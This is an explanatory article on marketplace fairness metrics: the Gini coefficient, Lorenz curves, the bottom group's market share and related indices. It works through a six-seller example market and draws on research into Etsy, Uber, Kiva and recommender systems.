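# Measuring fairness in online marketplaces: the Gini coefficient, the bottom group's market share and benchmarks that remove a feature's effect

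## What a marketplace fairness measure counts

An online marketplace is a website or app where one group of people offers something that another group is looking for. Etsy connects craft sellers with shoppers, Uber connects drivers with passengers, and Kiva, a non-profit micro-lending site, connects borrowers with lenders. Economists call this a two-sided market because each group needs the other. Anyone on the supply side, whether a seller, driver, freelancer or borrower, is a provider.

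Platforms decide which providers customers see and in what order, and a good deal of providers' income depends on those decisions. A fairness measure is a number that describes how something providers receive, such as sales, is spread among them. Two analysts studying the same marketplace in the same year can get very different numbers if they count different things.

### From pool to outcome

The pool is the full set of providers that a measure covers, including those whom no buyer ever sees. When a buyer types a search or opens the app, the platform picks some candidates from the pool and ranks them. *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The system retrieves candidates, estimates from past behaviour how relevant each one is, displays a ranked list, records the clicks, and revises its estimates before the next search. The buyer either chooses a provider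 from the list or leaves.

Buyers look mostly at the top of a list, a habit known as position bias. Researchers therefore estimate a provider's exposure, meaning how much attention the platform gives it, from the places it occupies. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule that gives place *r* a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1). First place counts 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and sixth 0.36. In a list of six, the top provider then gets 30% of the exposure and the bottom one 11%, no matter how similar the two are. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) is based on this mismatch between attention and relevance. When six candidates are almost equally relevant, tiny differences still decide their order, and the gap in attention is far wider than the gap in relevance.

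Clicks then shape the next ranking, but they are poor evidence of what buyers want because buyers only click on items they have looked at. *Beyond Exposure* models the chance of a click as the chance that the buyer looks at an item multiplied by the chance that the item is relevant. An item that suits half of all buyers but sits where only one in ten looks would get clicks from 5% of buyers, while an item that suits a fifth of buyers and sits where everyone looks would get clicks from 20%. A platform that treated clicks as a measure of quality would keep the weaker item on top, and it would get no evidence about items it left off the list.

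Past sales lead to more sales in the same way. Stanton, Ananthram and colleagues (2019), who worked on Etsy's search engine, say in *Revenue, Relevance, Arbitrage and More* that reviews, sales counts and best-seller labels send more buyers to the sellers who already have the most. They call this the Matthew effect, the rich getting richer, and report that the top few per cent of Etsy's sellers made most of its sales. They acknowledge that successful sellers often have better products and commercial strategies, so the concentration alone doesn't prove that feedback caused it.

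Fairness is also hard to judge provider by provider because only one provider can be first in a ranking, whereas a bank can in principle approve every loan applicant. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) stress in *Fairness in Ranking* that a candidate's result depends on who else is in the ranking, so a provider can drop to a lower position without changing anything.

### Choices that come before the formula

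To compute an inequality figure, an analyst must define the population and what counts as its wealth. Stanton and colleagues list several possibilities for Etsy. The population could be tenths of the seller base or only the sellers in a particular dataset, and wealth could be purchases or search traffic.

The outcome is the quantity whose distribution the analyst measures, such as exposure, sales or income. Exposure is what a platform controls most directly, and it is easy to compute from ranked lists, but providers live on their income. Suppose two restaurants on a delivery app each get 1,000 views, one at dinner time and the other in mid-afternoon. If 5% of the dinner-time viewers order and 1% of the afternoon viewers do, the restaurants get 50 and 10 orders despite equal exposure. For this reason, Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exposure* for measuring income, which they model as exposure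 multiplied by what a unit of exposure earns at that time and place. However, income depends on buyers' decisions as well as the platform's, so an unequal result could come from either.

Even a measure based on money can be defined in more than one way. *Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2022), a study of Kiva, uses dollars raised per day as its main outcome rather than the number of days a borrower waits for the full loan, because large loans take longer to fill whatever lenders think of the borrower. A borrower who raises $300 in three days has a shorter wait than one who raises $2,000 in ten days, but raises only $100 a day compared with $200.

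The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of outcome. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK. Uber counts working time from the moment a driver sets off for a pick-up, and on that definition average pay between 2020 and 2024 was £29.46 an hour. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a job, which lowers the average to £15.98. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. In the year after Uber brought in fares that vary trip by trip, inflation-adjusted hourly pay was 3% lower than the year before on Uber's definition and 14% lower on the tribunal's. A fairness measure that used Uber's definition would treat two drivers as equals if their trips paid alike, even if one waited five minutes between jobs and the other waited an hour.

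When sellers have many products, a measure can likewise count either each seller's total or the average per product. Li and colleagues, in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, divide each provider's exposure by the number of items in its catalogue. A shop with ten listings that each get 50 views then scores the same as a shop with one listing that gets 50 views. This makes sense if the concern is that the ranking favours some products over others, but it hides that the larger shop gets ten times as many views in total.

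Measured fairness also depends on the period covered. If a platform always shows six equally good providers in the same order, the 30% and 11% above never change. If it rotates them so that each occupies every place once, exposure is unequal after one list and exactly equal after six. Biega and colleagues concluded that no single ranking can give everyone the attention they deserve and that fairness has to be judged over a series of rankings. The length of the series depends on taste and purpose. In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, Bokányi and Hannak (2019) measured inequality among simulated drivers after one week of work. Athey and colleagues also worked week by week, because borrowers listed in the same week compete for roughly the same lenders, whereas pooling ten years of data would mix in changes in the number of lenders. In *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided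 Marketplaces*, Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) at LinkedIn added up what each member gains from being shown over many sessions and discounted the older ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, an appearance ten days ago counts about a third as much as one today.

Measuring over a long period averages out luck, but it can also hide real differences. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to averaging attention over searches as if all searches were alike. A dentist who comes first when people look for a good dentist and last when they look for malpractice cases collects the same total attention as a colleague with those positions reversed, but the two are not treated equally. Searches also differ in volume, so a seller who ranks first for a rare phrase and low for a popular one has less exposure than an unweighted average of ranks suggests.

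The choice of pool is the easiest to overlook, and it can outweigh the others. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, estimated that online freelancing platforms had 163 million registered profiles. About 19 million of these had ever obtained work, and about 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. The two smaller figures are rough, since only a handful of platforms publish them, but their order of magnitude is enough here. Counting every registered profile adds some 144 million zeros that disappear if the analyst counts only profiles with at least one job. Music streaming also has a large pool of items with little or no activity. Of the 253 million tracks available in 2025, 120.5 million received ten streams or fewer that year, according to figures from the data company Luminate reported by Hypebot, a music-industry news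 site.

Leaving out providers whom buyers never saw removes the people a ranking may have treated worst. Li and colleagues keep these providers when measuring exposure. Some inequality formulas use the logarithm of each provider's exposure, which is undefined at zero, so they add a tiny constant to every value. But many registered profiles belong to people who signed up once and never came back, and their zeros are weak evidence of how the platform treats those who want work. The best pool is probably everyone who was available during the period, but outsiders can rarely tell who was. Data cleaning can also shrink a pool in a way that is easy to miss. In their beer-review data, Li and colleagues merged 614 breweries with fewer than ten beers each into one artificial provider, which left 637 providers. This makes the data easier to handle but hides how those small breweries fared relative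 to one another.

### Groups, individuals, photographs and trade

Group fairness compares categories of provider that the analyst has chosen in advance. A freelance site fails this test if women's profiles get half the average exposure of men's profiles for the same kind of work. Individual fairness compares one provider with another, so two plumbers with the same ratings and prices should get about the same number of views. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, observes that researchers have never agreed on how to measure similarity between individuals. Most individual measures therefore ignore similarity and record how much exposure varies across all providers, which means that a gap between an excellent plumber and a careless one also counts as unfairness.

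Biega and colleagues still account for merit by asking that attention be proportional to relevance. But their relevance scores come from the platform's own system, and a system trained on biased clicks will produce biased scores. They suggest equal attention instead when analysts suspect the ranking is biased and cannot confidently correct it.

Individuals can be treated very unequally even when group averages are equal. If three women get 10 views each and three men get 30, 0 and 0, both groups average 10 views, although two of the men get none. But if every individual gets attention in proportion to relevance, every group does too. Balagopalan and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of measures, the unfairness to the worst-treated group can never exceed the unfairness to the worst-treated individual.

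Athey and colleagues divide the features that buyers react to into types, which the provider cannot easily change, and styles, which the provider can. A borrower's age is a type, for example, and smiling in the profile photo is a style. Classifying a feature requires judging how much effort it takes to change, and some cases are debatable, such as dark hair, which counts as a style in the Kiva study. The distinction matters in practice because a platform can advise providers to change their style, but not their type.

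Efficiency is the amount of successful trade a market produces. A site where 30 of every 100 visitors buy something is more efficient than one where 20 do, regardless of who makes the sales. Athey and colleagues measure efficiency by the number or volume of transactions, which covers only part of what buyers care about. A platform can become more efficient and less fair at the same time, or the reverse, so the two need separate measures.

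### Six sellers, four markets

In a small example market, six sellers offer similar goods. Their appeal to buyers, leaving aside photographs and rankings, is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Each seller's weight represents everything that draws buyers to it, and its market share is its weight divided by the total weight of all six. If the weights equal appeal, they total 12, so seller 5 has 3/12, or 25%, of sales, and the next buyer has a one-in-four chance of choosing seller 5.

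In Market A, weights equal appeal and nothing else matters.

In Market B, sellers 5 and 6 have a feature that doubles their weight, such as a smile in the profile photo. The weights become 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 6.

In Market C, sellers 1 and 2 have the feature instead, and the weights are 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

In Market D nobody has the feature, but the platform's ranking gives the least appealing sellers so much more exposure that the order reverses and the weights become 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

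| Seller | Appeal | Market A | Market B | Market C | Market D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.3% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.3% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 8.3% |
| Total weight | 12 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Seller 3 has the same weight in all four markets, but its share drops from 16.7% to 11.1% when sellers 5 and 6 start to smile, because shares must add up to 100%. For the same reason, the table doesn't measure efficiency. If the smiles brought in extra buyers, seller 3 might sell as much in Market B as in Market A and still have a smaller share. Market D has the same six percentages as Market A, but they belong to different sellers.

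Three measures can summarise a table like this. The Gini coefficient, a number from 0 towards 1, measures how unequal the whole distribution is. The bottom-group share is the combined market share of the lowest-ranked sellers, for example the bottom third. A no-effect benchmark is the set of outcomes that would occur if one feature had no influence, and comparing it with the actual outcomes shows how much of the result is due to that feature. For the smile in Markets B and C, that benchmark is Market A.

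## The Gini coefficient: inequality across all providers

The Gini coefficient summarizes a distribution, such as one column of market shares in the table above, as a single number between 0 and 1. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published it in 1912, building on a graph that Max Lorenz introduced in 1905. Economists mostly use it to measure income inequality within a country, but it works just as well for sales or exposure on a platform.

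### From the Lorenz curve to a single number

To draw a Lorenz curve, an analyst ranks sellers from lowest sales to highest and adds up their shares of total sales one at a time. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of sellers counted so far, *p*, and the vertical axis shows those sellers' combined share of all sales, *L*(*p*). If every seller sold the same amount, the curve would be a diagonal line. The more unequal the sales, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

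| Share of sales held by the bottom | 1 seller | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers | All 6 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sales | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% | 0 |
| Market A | 8.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.222 |
| Market B | 5.6% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.370 |
| Market C | 14.3% | 28.6% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 78.6% | 100% | 0.095 |
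| Market D | 8.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.222 |

The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is ½, so

*G* = (½ − ∫*L*(*p*)d*p*) / ½ = 1 − 2∫*L*(*p*)d*p*,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. With six sellers, the curve consists of six straight pieces. In Market A the area beneath them is 0.389, which gives *G* = 1 − 0.778 = 0.222.

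The same number comes from comparing sellers in pairs, without any graph:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*μ*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the sales of seller *i*, *n* is the number of sellers and *μ* is their average sales. Six sellers make 36 ordered pairs, counting each seller paired with itself. If each unit of weight in Market A is one sale, the gaps in sales across these pairs add up to 32 and average sales are 2, so *G* = 32/(2 × 36 × 2) = 0.222. The average gap is 32/36 = 0.89 sales, which is 44% of average sales, and the Gini is half of that. Doubling any Gini therefore gives the average gap between two sellers as a fraction of average sales.

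In Market B the gaps add up to 80 and the mean is 3, so the Gini is 80/216 = 0.370. In Market C the Gini is 16/168 = 0.095. The same smile raises the Gini when the strongest sellers have it and lowers the Gini when the weakest do.

Market D has the same Gini coefficient as Market A, even though its ranking has reversed the order of the sellers. Both formulas use only the list of amounts, not which seller each amount belongs to. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, treat this impartiality as a property that all inequality measures share. It makes sense for household incomes, because a country is just as unequal after two households swap incomes. On a platform it is a serious limitation, since buyers may have good reasons to prefer some sellers.

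An analyst who trusts the appeal scores can avoid this problem by dividing each seller's sales by its appeal before computing the Gini. In Market A, every ratio is then 1 and the Gini is 0. In Market D, the ratios range from 3 down to 1/3 and the Gini is 0.410. But analysts of real markets rarely know sellers' true appeal, and a platform's relevance scores can be biased.

### How the score responds to changes

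If every seller's sales double, the gaps and the mean both double, so the Gini stays the same. This scale invariance lets an analyst compare a small market with a large one, or sales in dollars with sales in euros. Not everyone accepts it as a principle. When sales double in Market A, the gap between sellers 1 and 6 grows from 2 to 4, and Schwartz and Winship note that the economist Hugh Dalton, writing in 1920, thought proportional gains like these increased inequality. Equal gains lower the Gini. If every seller in Market A makes one extra sale, the gaps stay the same while the mean rises from 2 to 3, so the Gini drops to 0.148.

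Moving sales from a richer seller to a poorer one also lowers the Gini, as long as the receiver doesn't end up ahead of the giver. If one sale moves from seller 6 to seller 1 in Market A, the Gini falls from 0.222 to 0.139. Some established inequality measures fail this test. Schwartz and Winship apply the standard deviation of log incomes to nine people with $1 each and one with $1 million. When the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, that measure rises from 1.80 to 2.28. The Gini falls from about 0.9 to 0.8.

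The Gini gives no extra weight to the very bottom of the market. When a sale moves from a richer seller to a poorer one and nobody changes rank, the fall in the Gini depends on how many places apart the two sellers are, not on how poor the receiver is. Moving a sale from the 20th-poorest seller to the 10th-poorest has the same effect as moving it from the richest seller to the one ten places below.

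The Gini is 0 when all sellers sell the same amount, but it never reaches 1. If one seller makes every sale, *G* = 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.833 for six and 0.999 for a thousand. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) uses a version that divides by *n*(*n* − 1) instead of *n*². This leaves out the pairs of a seller with itself, so the maximum is 1 for a market of any size. Market A scores 0.267 on this version.

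The adjusted formula is useful when the six sellers are a sample from a larger population, but it works less well when they are the whole market. Two copies of Market A are surely as unequal as one, and the ordinary formula gives 0.222 for both. The adjusted formula gives 0.267 for one copy and 0.242 for two. With thousands of sellers, the two formulas give almost the same score, but anyone comparing scores for small markets should check which formula each analyst used.

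### Equal scores from different markets

In Market E, two sellers sell 2/3 of a unit each and the other four sell 8/3 each. (A unit could be a thousand orders.) In Market F, four sellers sell 4/3 each and two sell 10/3 each. Both markets have total sales of 12 units and a Gini of 0.222, the same as Market A. But the bottom third of sellers has only 11.1% of sales in Market E, where two sellers are far behind the rest, compared with 22.2% in Market F, where two are far ahead.

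The Lorenz curves of these two markets cross at the halfway point, where the bottom three sellers have 33.3% of sales in both markets. Market E's curve is lower than Market F's before that point and higher after it. The Gini measures only the total area, so the stretch where one market looks worse cancels the stretch where it looks better.

The economist Anthony Atkinson showed in 1970 why it matters whether Lorenz curves cross. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, as Aaberge et al. (2017) mention. Atkinson considered dividing a fixed total among people who all benefit from extra income, but benefit less from it as they get richer. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, summarise his result that one distribution's Lorenz curve lies above another's exactly when all such measures of total benefit rank it higher. Market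 C's curve is above Market A's along its whole length, and Market A's is above Market B's. So for anyone who accepts scale invariance, the order C, A, B doesn't depend on choosing the Gini.

Atkinson proved that whenever the curves cross, there are two measures that pass the tests above but rank the markets in opposite orders. In Markets E and F, for example, suppose each seller needs sales of 1 to cover its costs and gains nothing from selling more. The six sellers then get a total benefit of 5.33 in Market E and 6 in Market F, so Market F is better. If sellers keep benefiting until their sales reach 3, the totals are 12 and 11.33, and Market E is better.

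Lorenz curves often cross in real data. Schwartz and Winship compared the income distributions of 12 countries around 1950 and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs. The poorest fifth of people received 7.8% of income in India and 3.2% in Sweden, while the richest twentieth received 33.5% in India and 20.1% in Sweden. India had the higher Gini, at 0.451 compared with 0.425. Atkinson also proposed a family of measures with an adjustable setting for how much inequality at the bottom matters. India is more unequal when that setting is 0.5 (0.188 to 0.156), but Sweden is much more unequal when it is 2 (0.540 to 0.397).

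LIS's *Inequality and economics* (2017), a memorial essay on Atkinson, explains that any inequality index can be converted into a measure of social welfare, and vice versa. An analyst who reports only a Gini therefore takes a position, perhaps unintentionally, on how much each provider's gains count. Plotting the Lorenz curves alongside the score takes little work and shows whether that position affects the ranking.

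### Sellers with no sales

If six more sellers join Market A and sell nothing, the Gini rises from 0.222 to 0.611, even though the original six sellers' sales are unchanged. In general, if a fraction *f* of the pool has no sales and the Gini among the others is *G*₊, the Gini for the whole pool is *f* + (1 − *f*)*G*₊. Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.222 = 0.611.

On real platforms, this effect can outweigh all others. Kässi and colleagues estimate that 88% of registered freelancer profiles had never obtained work. Even if all the others had earned the same amount, the Gini across all profiles would be 0.88. If the Gini among those who had worked were 0.5, the overall score would be 0.94. A platform could therefore lower its score sharply by deleting dormant accounts.

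Departures can be just as misleading, because a platform that drives out its weakest sellers can appear fairer by reporting a lower Gini coefficient. If sellers 1 and 2 leave Market A, the Gini coefficient among the remaining four is 0.100, less than half of what it was.

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to judge how concentrated an industry is. It is the sum of the squared market shares, or the chance that two sales picked at random went to the same seller. In Market A it is 0.194. Adding six sellers with no sales leaves it unchanged, because their squared shares are zero, and losing sellers 1 and 2 raises it to 0.260. Unlike the Gini coefficient, the index measures only how concentrated sales are among the providers who make them, so it doesn't reflect how many providers sell nothing.

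*Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) includes Jain's index, which takes account of items with no exposure. It equals 1 divided by the product of the number of items and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If six of ten items get equal exposure and the other four get none, Jain's index is 0.6. Adding the six idle newcomers would halve Market A's score from 0.857 to 0.429, so the analyst still has to decide who belongs in the pool. The safest practice is to report the Gini for everyone who was available, the Gini among those with at least one sale, and the fraction with no sales.

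### Inequality that comes from luck

If buyers choose independently and at random among identical sellers, some will sell more than others by luck, so the Gini coefficient will be above zero even on a platform that treats every seller the same.

Sales of this kind roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. Vila and Saulo give the exact Gini for a large pool of sellers who average *λ* sales each:

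*G* = e^(−2*λ*) [*I*₀(2*λ*) + *I*₁(2*λ*)],

where *I*₀ and *I*₁ are standard mathematical functions (modified Bessel functions). There is an easier approximation. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is √*λ*, and two such counts typically differ by about 2√(*λ*/π). Dividing by twice the mean gives *G* ≈ 1/√(π*λ*).

| Average sales per seller | Gini from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
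| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

Halving this noise takes four times as many sales. If six sellers are equally likely to make each sale, the ordinary formula still gives a Gini of about 0.15 on average at ten sales each. If Market A's shares came from just 60 sales, its Gini of 0.222 would therefore be weak evidence that the sellers differed at all.

Leaving out sellers with no sales changes the baseline as well. *On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions* (2025) provides a formula for this case. When identical sellers average one sale each, about 37% of them sell nothing by chance. The Gini is 0.52 across all sellers and 0.25 among those with at least one sale.

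All of these figures leave out the Matthew effect, by which past sales attract new buyers. Suppose that each seller's chance of making the next sale is proportional to one plus its past sales. In a large pool of identical sellers, sales then follow a geometric distribution, in which low counts are the most common and a few sellers get very high ones. Vila and Saulo give its Gini as 1/(2 − *p*), where *p* is 1/(1 + *λ*). At an average of ten sales per seller, the Gini is 0.52, compared with 0.18 without the feedback. It never falls below 0.5 however long the market runs, because sellers who were lucky early keep their advantage. More data removes the Poisson noise but not this kind of inequality.

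It is debatable whether this second kind of inequality is unfair, since the sellers all started with the same chance. Either way, an analyst needs a baseline to interpret a Gini score. The analyst can get one by simulating the same number of sales among identical sellers many times and counting how often the simulated Gini is at least as high as the real one.

### When there are too few places to go round

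A recommender system shows each user a short list, and the list's length limits how equal or unequal exposure can be. Rampisela and colleagues calculated these limits for a system that shows *k* items to each of *m* users from a catalogue of *n*, counting every place on the list equally. In the most unequal realistic case, every user sees the same *k* items, and the Gini is 1 − *k*/*n*. It can't reach 1 because one item can't fill several places on the same list.

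Perfect equality is often impossible too, because the total number of places, *km*, must divide evenly among the *n* items. If dividing *km* by *n* leaves a remainder *r*, the lowest possible Gini is *r*(*n* − *r*)/(*kmn*).

Suppose three buyers each see three of six sellers, which makes nine places in total. The Gini can range from 0.167, when three sellers appear twice and three appear once, to 0.5, when all three buyers see the same three sellers. Now suppose two sellers appear on every list, the third place goes to a different seller each time, and the sixth seller never appears. The Gini is then 0.389, which looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1 but is closer to the highest possible value than to the lowest. Rampisela and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the Gini so that the fairest achievable result scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. The corrected score here is (0.389 − 0.167)/(0.5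 − 0.167) = 0.667.

The problem is worse when there are fewer places than items. A site with a million listings that shows ten of them to each of 1,000 visitors can't get its exposure Gini below 0.99, even if it never shows the same listing twice. Measuring over a longer period would help, since more visits mean more places.

The correction often changes little. Rampisela and colleagues tested seven recommenders on six datasets, with lists of ten items. On data from the music site Last.fm, with 2,823 items, the correction changed the fairest recommender's score from 0.781 to 0.775 and that of the one that recommends the most popular items from 0.995 to 0.999. It never changed the order of the recommenders. The correction matters most for short catalogues, such as insurance products, and for anyone who judges a score on its own instead of comparing two systems on the same data.

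No complete correction exists when analysts give higher places more weight to allow for position bias. With three items, two users and lists of three, the weighted Gini can only lie between 0.037 and 0.156. Rampisela and colleagues found these limits by trying every possible set of lists, which is impractical on a real catalogue, and they have no general formula for the fairest case when there are more places than items.

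They also tested how the measures respond to gradual improvement. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, everyone first saw the same ten items, and the researchers then replaced these one by one with items that nobody had yet seen. The share of the catalogue that users saw rose in a straight line, but the Gini fell slowly at first. It is roughly 1 − *P*², where *P* is the fraction of each list replaced, so replacing half of each list only brings it down to about 0.75. A platform that starts out very unequal can therefore improve a lot before its Gini falls much.

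In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Rampisela distinguishes three kinds of problem: faults in a measure's formula, faults that appear when researchers apply it to data, and considerations the formula leaves out. The exposure Gini has all three. It can't reach the ends of its scale, its scores in these tests cluster near 1, and it doesn't account for whether users want the items. Rescaling fixes only the first problem.

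### A poorer market can score better

Suppose a platform hides its better sellers so thoroughly that every seller in Market A makes only one sale. Total sales fall from 12 to 6, and four sellers lose sales while none gain, yet the Gini improves from 0.222 to 0. A measure that rewards equality for its own sake can improve after a change that helps no one. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

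The usual reply is that the Gini was never meant to measure how well a market is doing, so analysts should report efficiency beside it. Readers will then notice that sales have halved. Reporting both measures addresses the practical worry, but it doesn't settle how much efficiency is worth giving up for a lower Gini.

Economists can combine both in one formula. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) describes the generalised Lorenz curve, which multiplies each point of the ordinary curve by the average income. If one market's generalised curve is higher at every point, that market scores higher on a wide range of welfare measures. Market A's curve is never below that of the levelled-down market and is above it for most of its length, so the levelled-down market scores lower on these measures.

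Twice the area under the generalised curve equals *μ*(1 − *G*), the welfare measure that corresponds to the Gini. It is 2 × 0.778 = 1.56 for Market A and 1 for the levelled-down market. But by this measure, Market A is also no better than a market in which everyone sold 1.56, which would have complete equality but 22% fewer sales. Some people would reject that trade-off and others would gladly accept it, which is a good reason to publish the mean and the Gini separately as well.

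Averaging a fairness score and an efficiency score can mislead. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) address this problem for recommenders in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, using relevance (how well the items suit the users) in place of efficiency. They estimate the best fairness achievable at each level of relevance, then measure how far a system is from a chosen point on that frontier. In their illustration, the system with the highest average of the two scores (0.55) is 0.582 from the frontier's midpoint, while another with a lower average (0.5) is only 0.376 away. Someone still has to choose the target point, but the method makes that choice explicit.

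### Inequality within and between groups

The Gini coefficient for a whole market doesn't show whether the inequality is between groups, such as new and established sellers, or within them. It also doesn't always divide exactly into those two parts. Suppose one group has two sellers with sales of 1 and 3, and another has two sellers with sales of 2 each. The group averages are equal, but every seller in the first group differs by 1 from every seller in the second. The Gini counts these differences, which are neither inequality within a group nor a difference between group averages.

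The Theil index avoids this. Its formula is

*T* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ/*μ*) ln(*x*ᵢ/*μ*),

where a seller with no sales contributes zero. The index is 0 when all sales are equal and ln *n* when one seller has everything. For any division into groups, it is exactly the sum of two parts. The within-group part is the average of the groups' own Theil indices, weighted by their shares of total sales. The between-group part is the index that would result if every seller had its group's average sales.

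In Market B, the Theil index is 0.250. If sellers 5 and 6, who smile, form one group and the other four form another, 0.231 of this (92%) lies between the groups and 0.019 within them. This split shows where the inequality lies, but not how much of it smiling causes. In Market A, where nobody benefits from a smile, the same grouping gives 0.059 between the groups and 0.028 within them. The between-group part is still 68%, because sellers 5 and 6 outsell the others even without a benefit from smiling.

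The Theil index belongs to a family called generalised entropy indices, all of which split in this way. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2022), in *Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design*, used another member of the family in a simulated stock exchange. They trained a system to set trading fees that balance the exchange's profit against equality of profits among traders, with an adjustable weight for each group. When they changed the weights, the fees shifted in favour of the group with the highest weight. Traders' profits can be negative, and the Theil index can't handle losses because negative numbers have no real logarithm, so they chose an index that squares each trader's profit relative to the average.

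Although the index splits cleanly, it has the Gini's other weaknesses. It gives Markets A and D the same score, and adding six sellers with no sales to Market A raises it from 0.087 to 0.780. Its scale is also harder to explain to a general audience, because the maximum depends on the number of sellers and the score has no simple interpretation as a gap between two sellers.

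## The market share of the bottom group

The bottom-group share is the combined market share of the lowest-ranked providers. It measures only how these providers fare, while the Gini coefficient gives them no extra weight.

*Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms*, by Biswas, Patro and colleagues, simulates a system that shows each customer the 20 most relevant items. Among 855 local businesses in New York, the least visible half received 32% of all exposure when relevance was a business's rating divided by its distance from the customer, and 5% when a standard model trained on past ratings scored relevance. Among 17,632 artists on Last.fm, the least visible half received 11%.

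### One point on the Lorenz curve

If the analyst ranks sellers by outcome, the share of the bottom fraction *α* is the height of the Lorenz curve at that point:

*S*(*α*) = *L*(*α*).

When the bottom group includes only part of a seller, the analyst counts the same fraction of that seller's sales. The bottom quarter of six sellers is one and a half sellers, so the group's share in Market A is 8.3% plus half of 8.3%, or 12.5%.

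The share also has a simple link to averages. In a pool of *n* sellers with average sales *μ*, the bottom group has *αn* members. If their average is *m*, they sell *αnm* in total, out of *nμ* for the whole market. Dividing one by the other gives

*S*(*α*) = *α* × *m*/*μ*.

In Market A, the bottom third averages 1 and the market averages 2, so the share is 1/3 × 1/2 = 16.7%. In Market B, the averages are 1 and 3, so the share is 11.1%. In Market C, they are 2 and 2.33, so the share is 28.6%. The share can't exceed *α*, because the bottom group can't average more than the whole market.

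For the New York businesses, the formula converts shares into numbers of appearances in recommendation lists. The average business appeared in 261 lists. With the distance-based scores, the bottom half averaged 64% of that, or about 167 appearances, compared with about 26 under the trained model.

The bottom group's share can change even when its sales don't. Sellers 1 and 2 make one sale each in all three markets, but their share is lower in Market B than in Market A. In the levelled-down market, where everyone makes one sale, their share is 33.3%, double Market A's figure. The group's average sales per seller are therefore worth reporting alongside the share.

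### Conditional value at risk

Financial analysts use the same kind of average, called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, to measure how bad the worst outcomes are. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines it as the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile, and notes that bank regulators now use it to set minimum capital requirements. *Estimation of Quantile Functionals in Linear Model* (2024) lists the Lorenz curve as a closely related concept. In the formula above, the bottom group's share is the lower-tail version of this average, divided by the overall average and multiplied by *α*.

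Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, applied conditional value at risk to the consumers in a two-sided market. They sort consumers into groups, for example by favourite film genre, and work out how much of the best achievable relevance each group misses on average. With *G* groups and a setting *β* between 0 and 1, the measure is the lowest value, over all thresholds *τ*, of

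*τ* + Σ max(loss − *τ*, 0) / ((1 − *β*)*G*),

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose four groups lose 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and *β* is 0.5. A threshold of 20% leaves only the last group above it, by 20 points, so the result is 20% + 20%/2 = 30%. This is the average loss of the worst two groups. In general, the formula averages the worst 1 − *β* of groups, although Seputis and colleagues describe it as the worst *β*.

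At *β* = 0, the measure is the average loss over all groups, and as *β* approaches 1 it becomes the worst group's loss. With few groups, it reaches that point well before *β* = 1. Seputis and colleagues used *β* = 0.95 in some tests on Amazon data divided into 18 groups. Five per cent of 18 is less than one group, so the measure equalled the worst group's loss. When they optimised for the average consumer or the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups received recommendations 20–40% less relevant than advantaged groups did. Optimising conditional value at risk narrowed the gap.

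### Who counts as the bottom

An analyst can define the bottom group by outcome, by a ranking that predates the policy (such as quality), or by a fixed attribute (such as gender). In the example market, appeal can serve as the prior ranking.

| Market | Bottom third by sales | Bottom third by prior appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| B | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| C | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| D | 16.7% | 50.0% |

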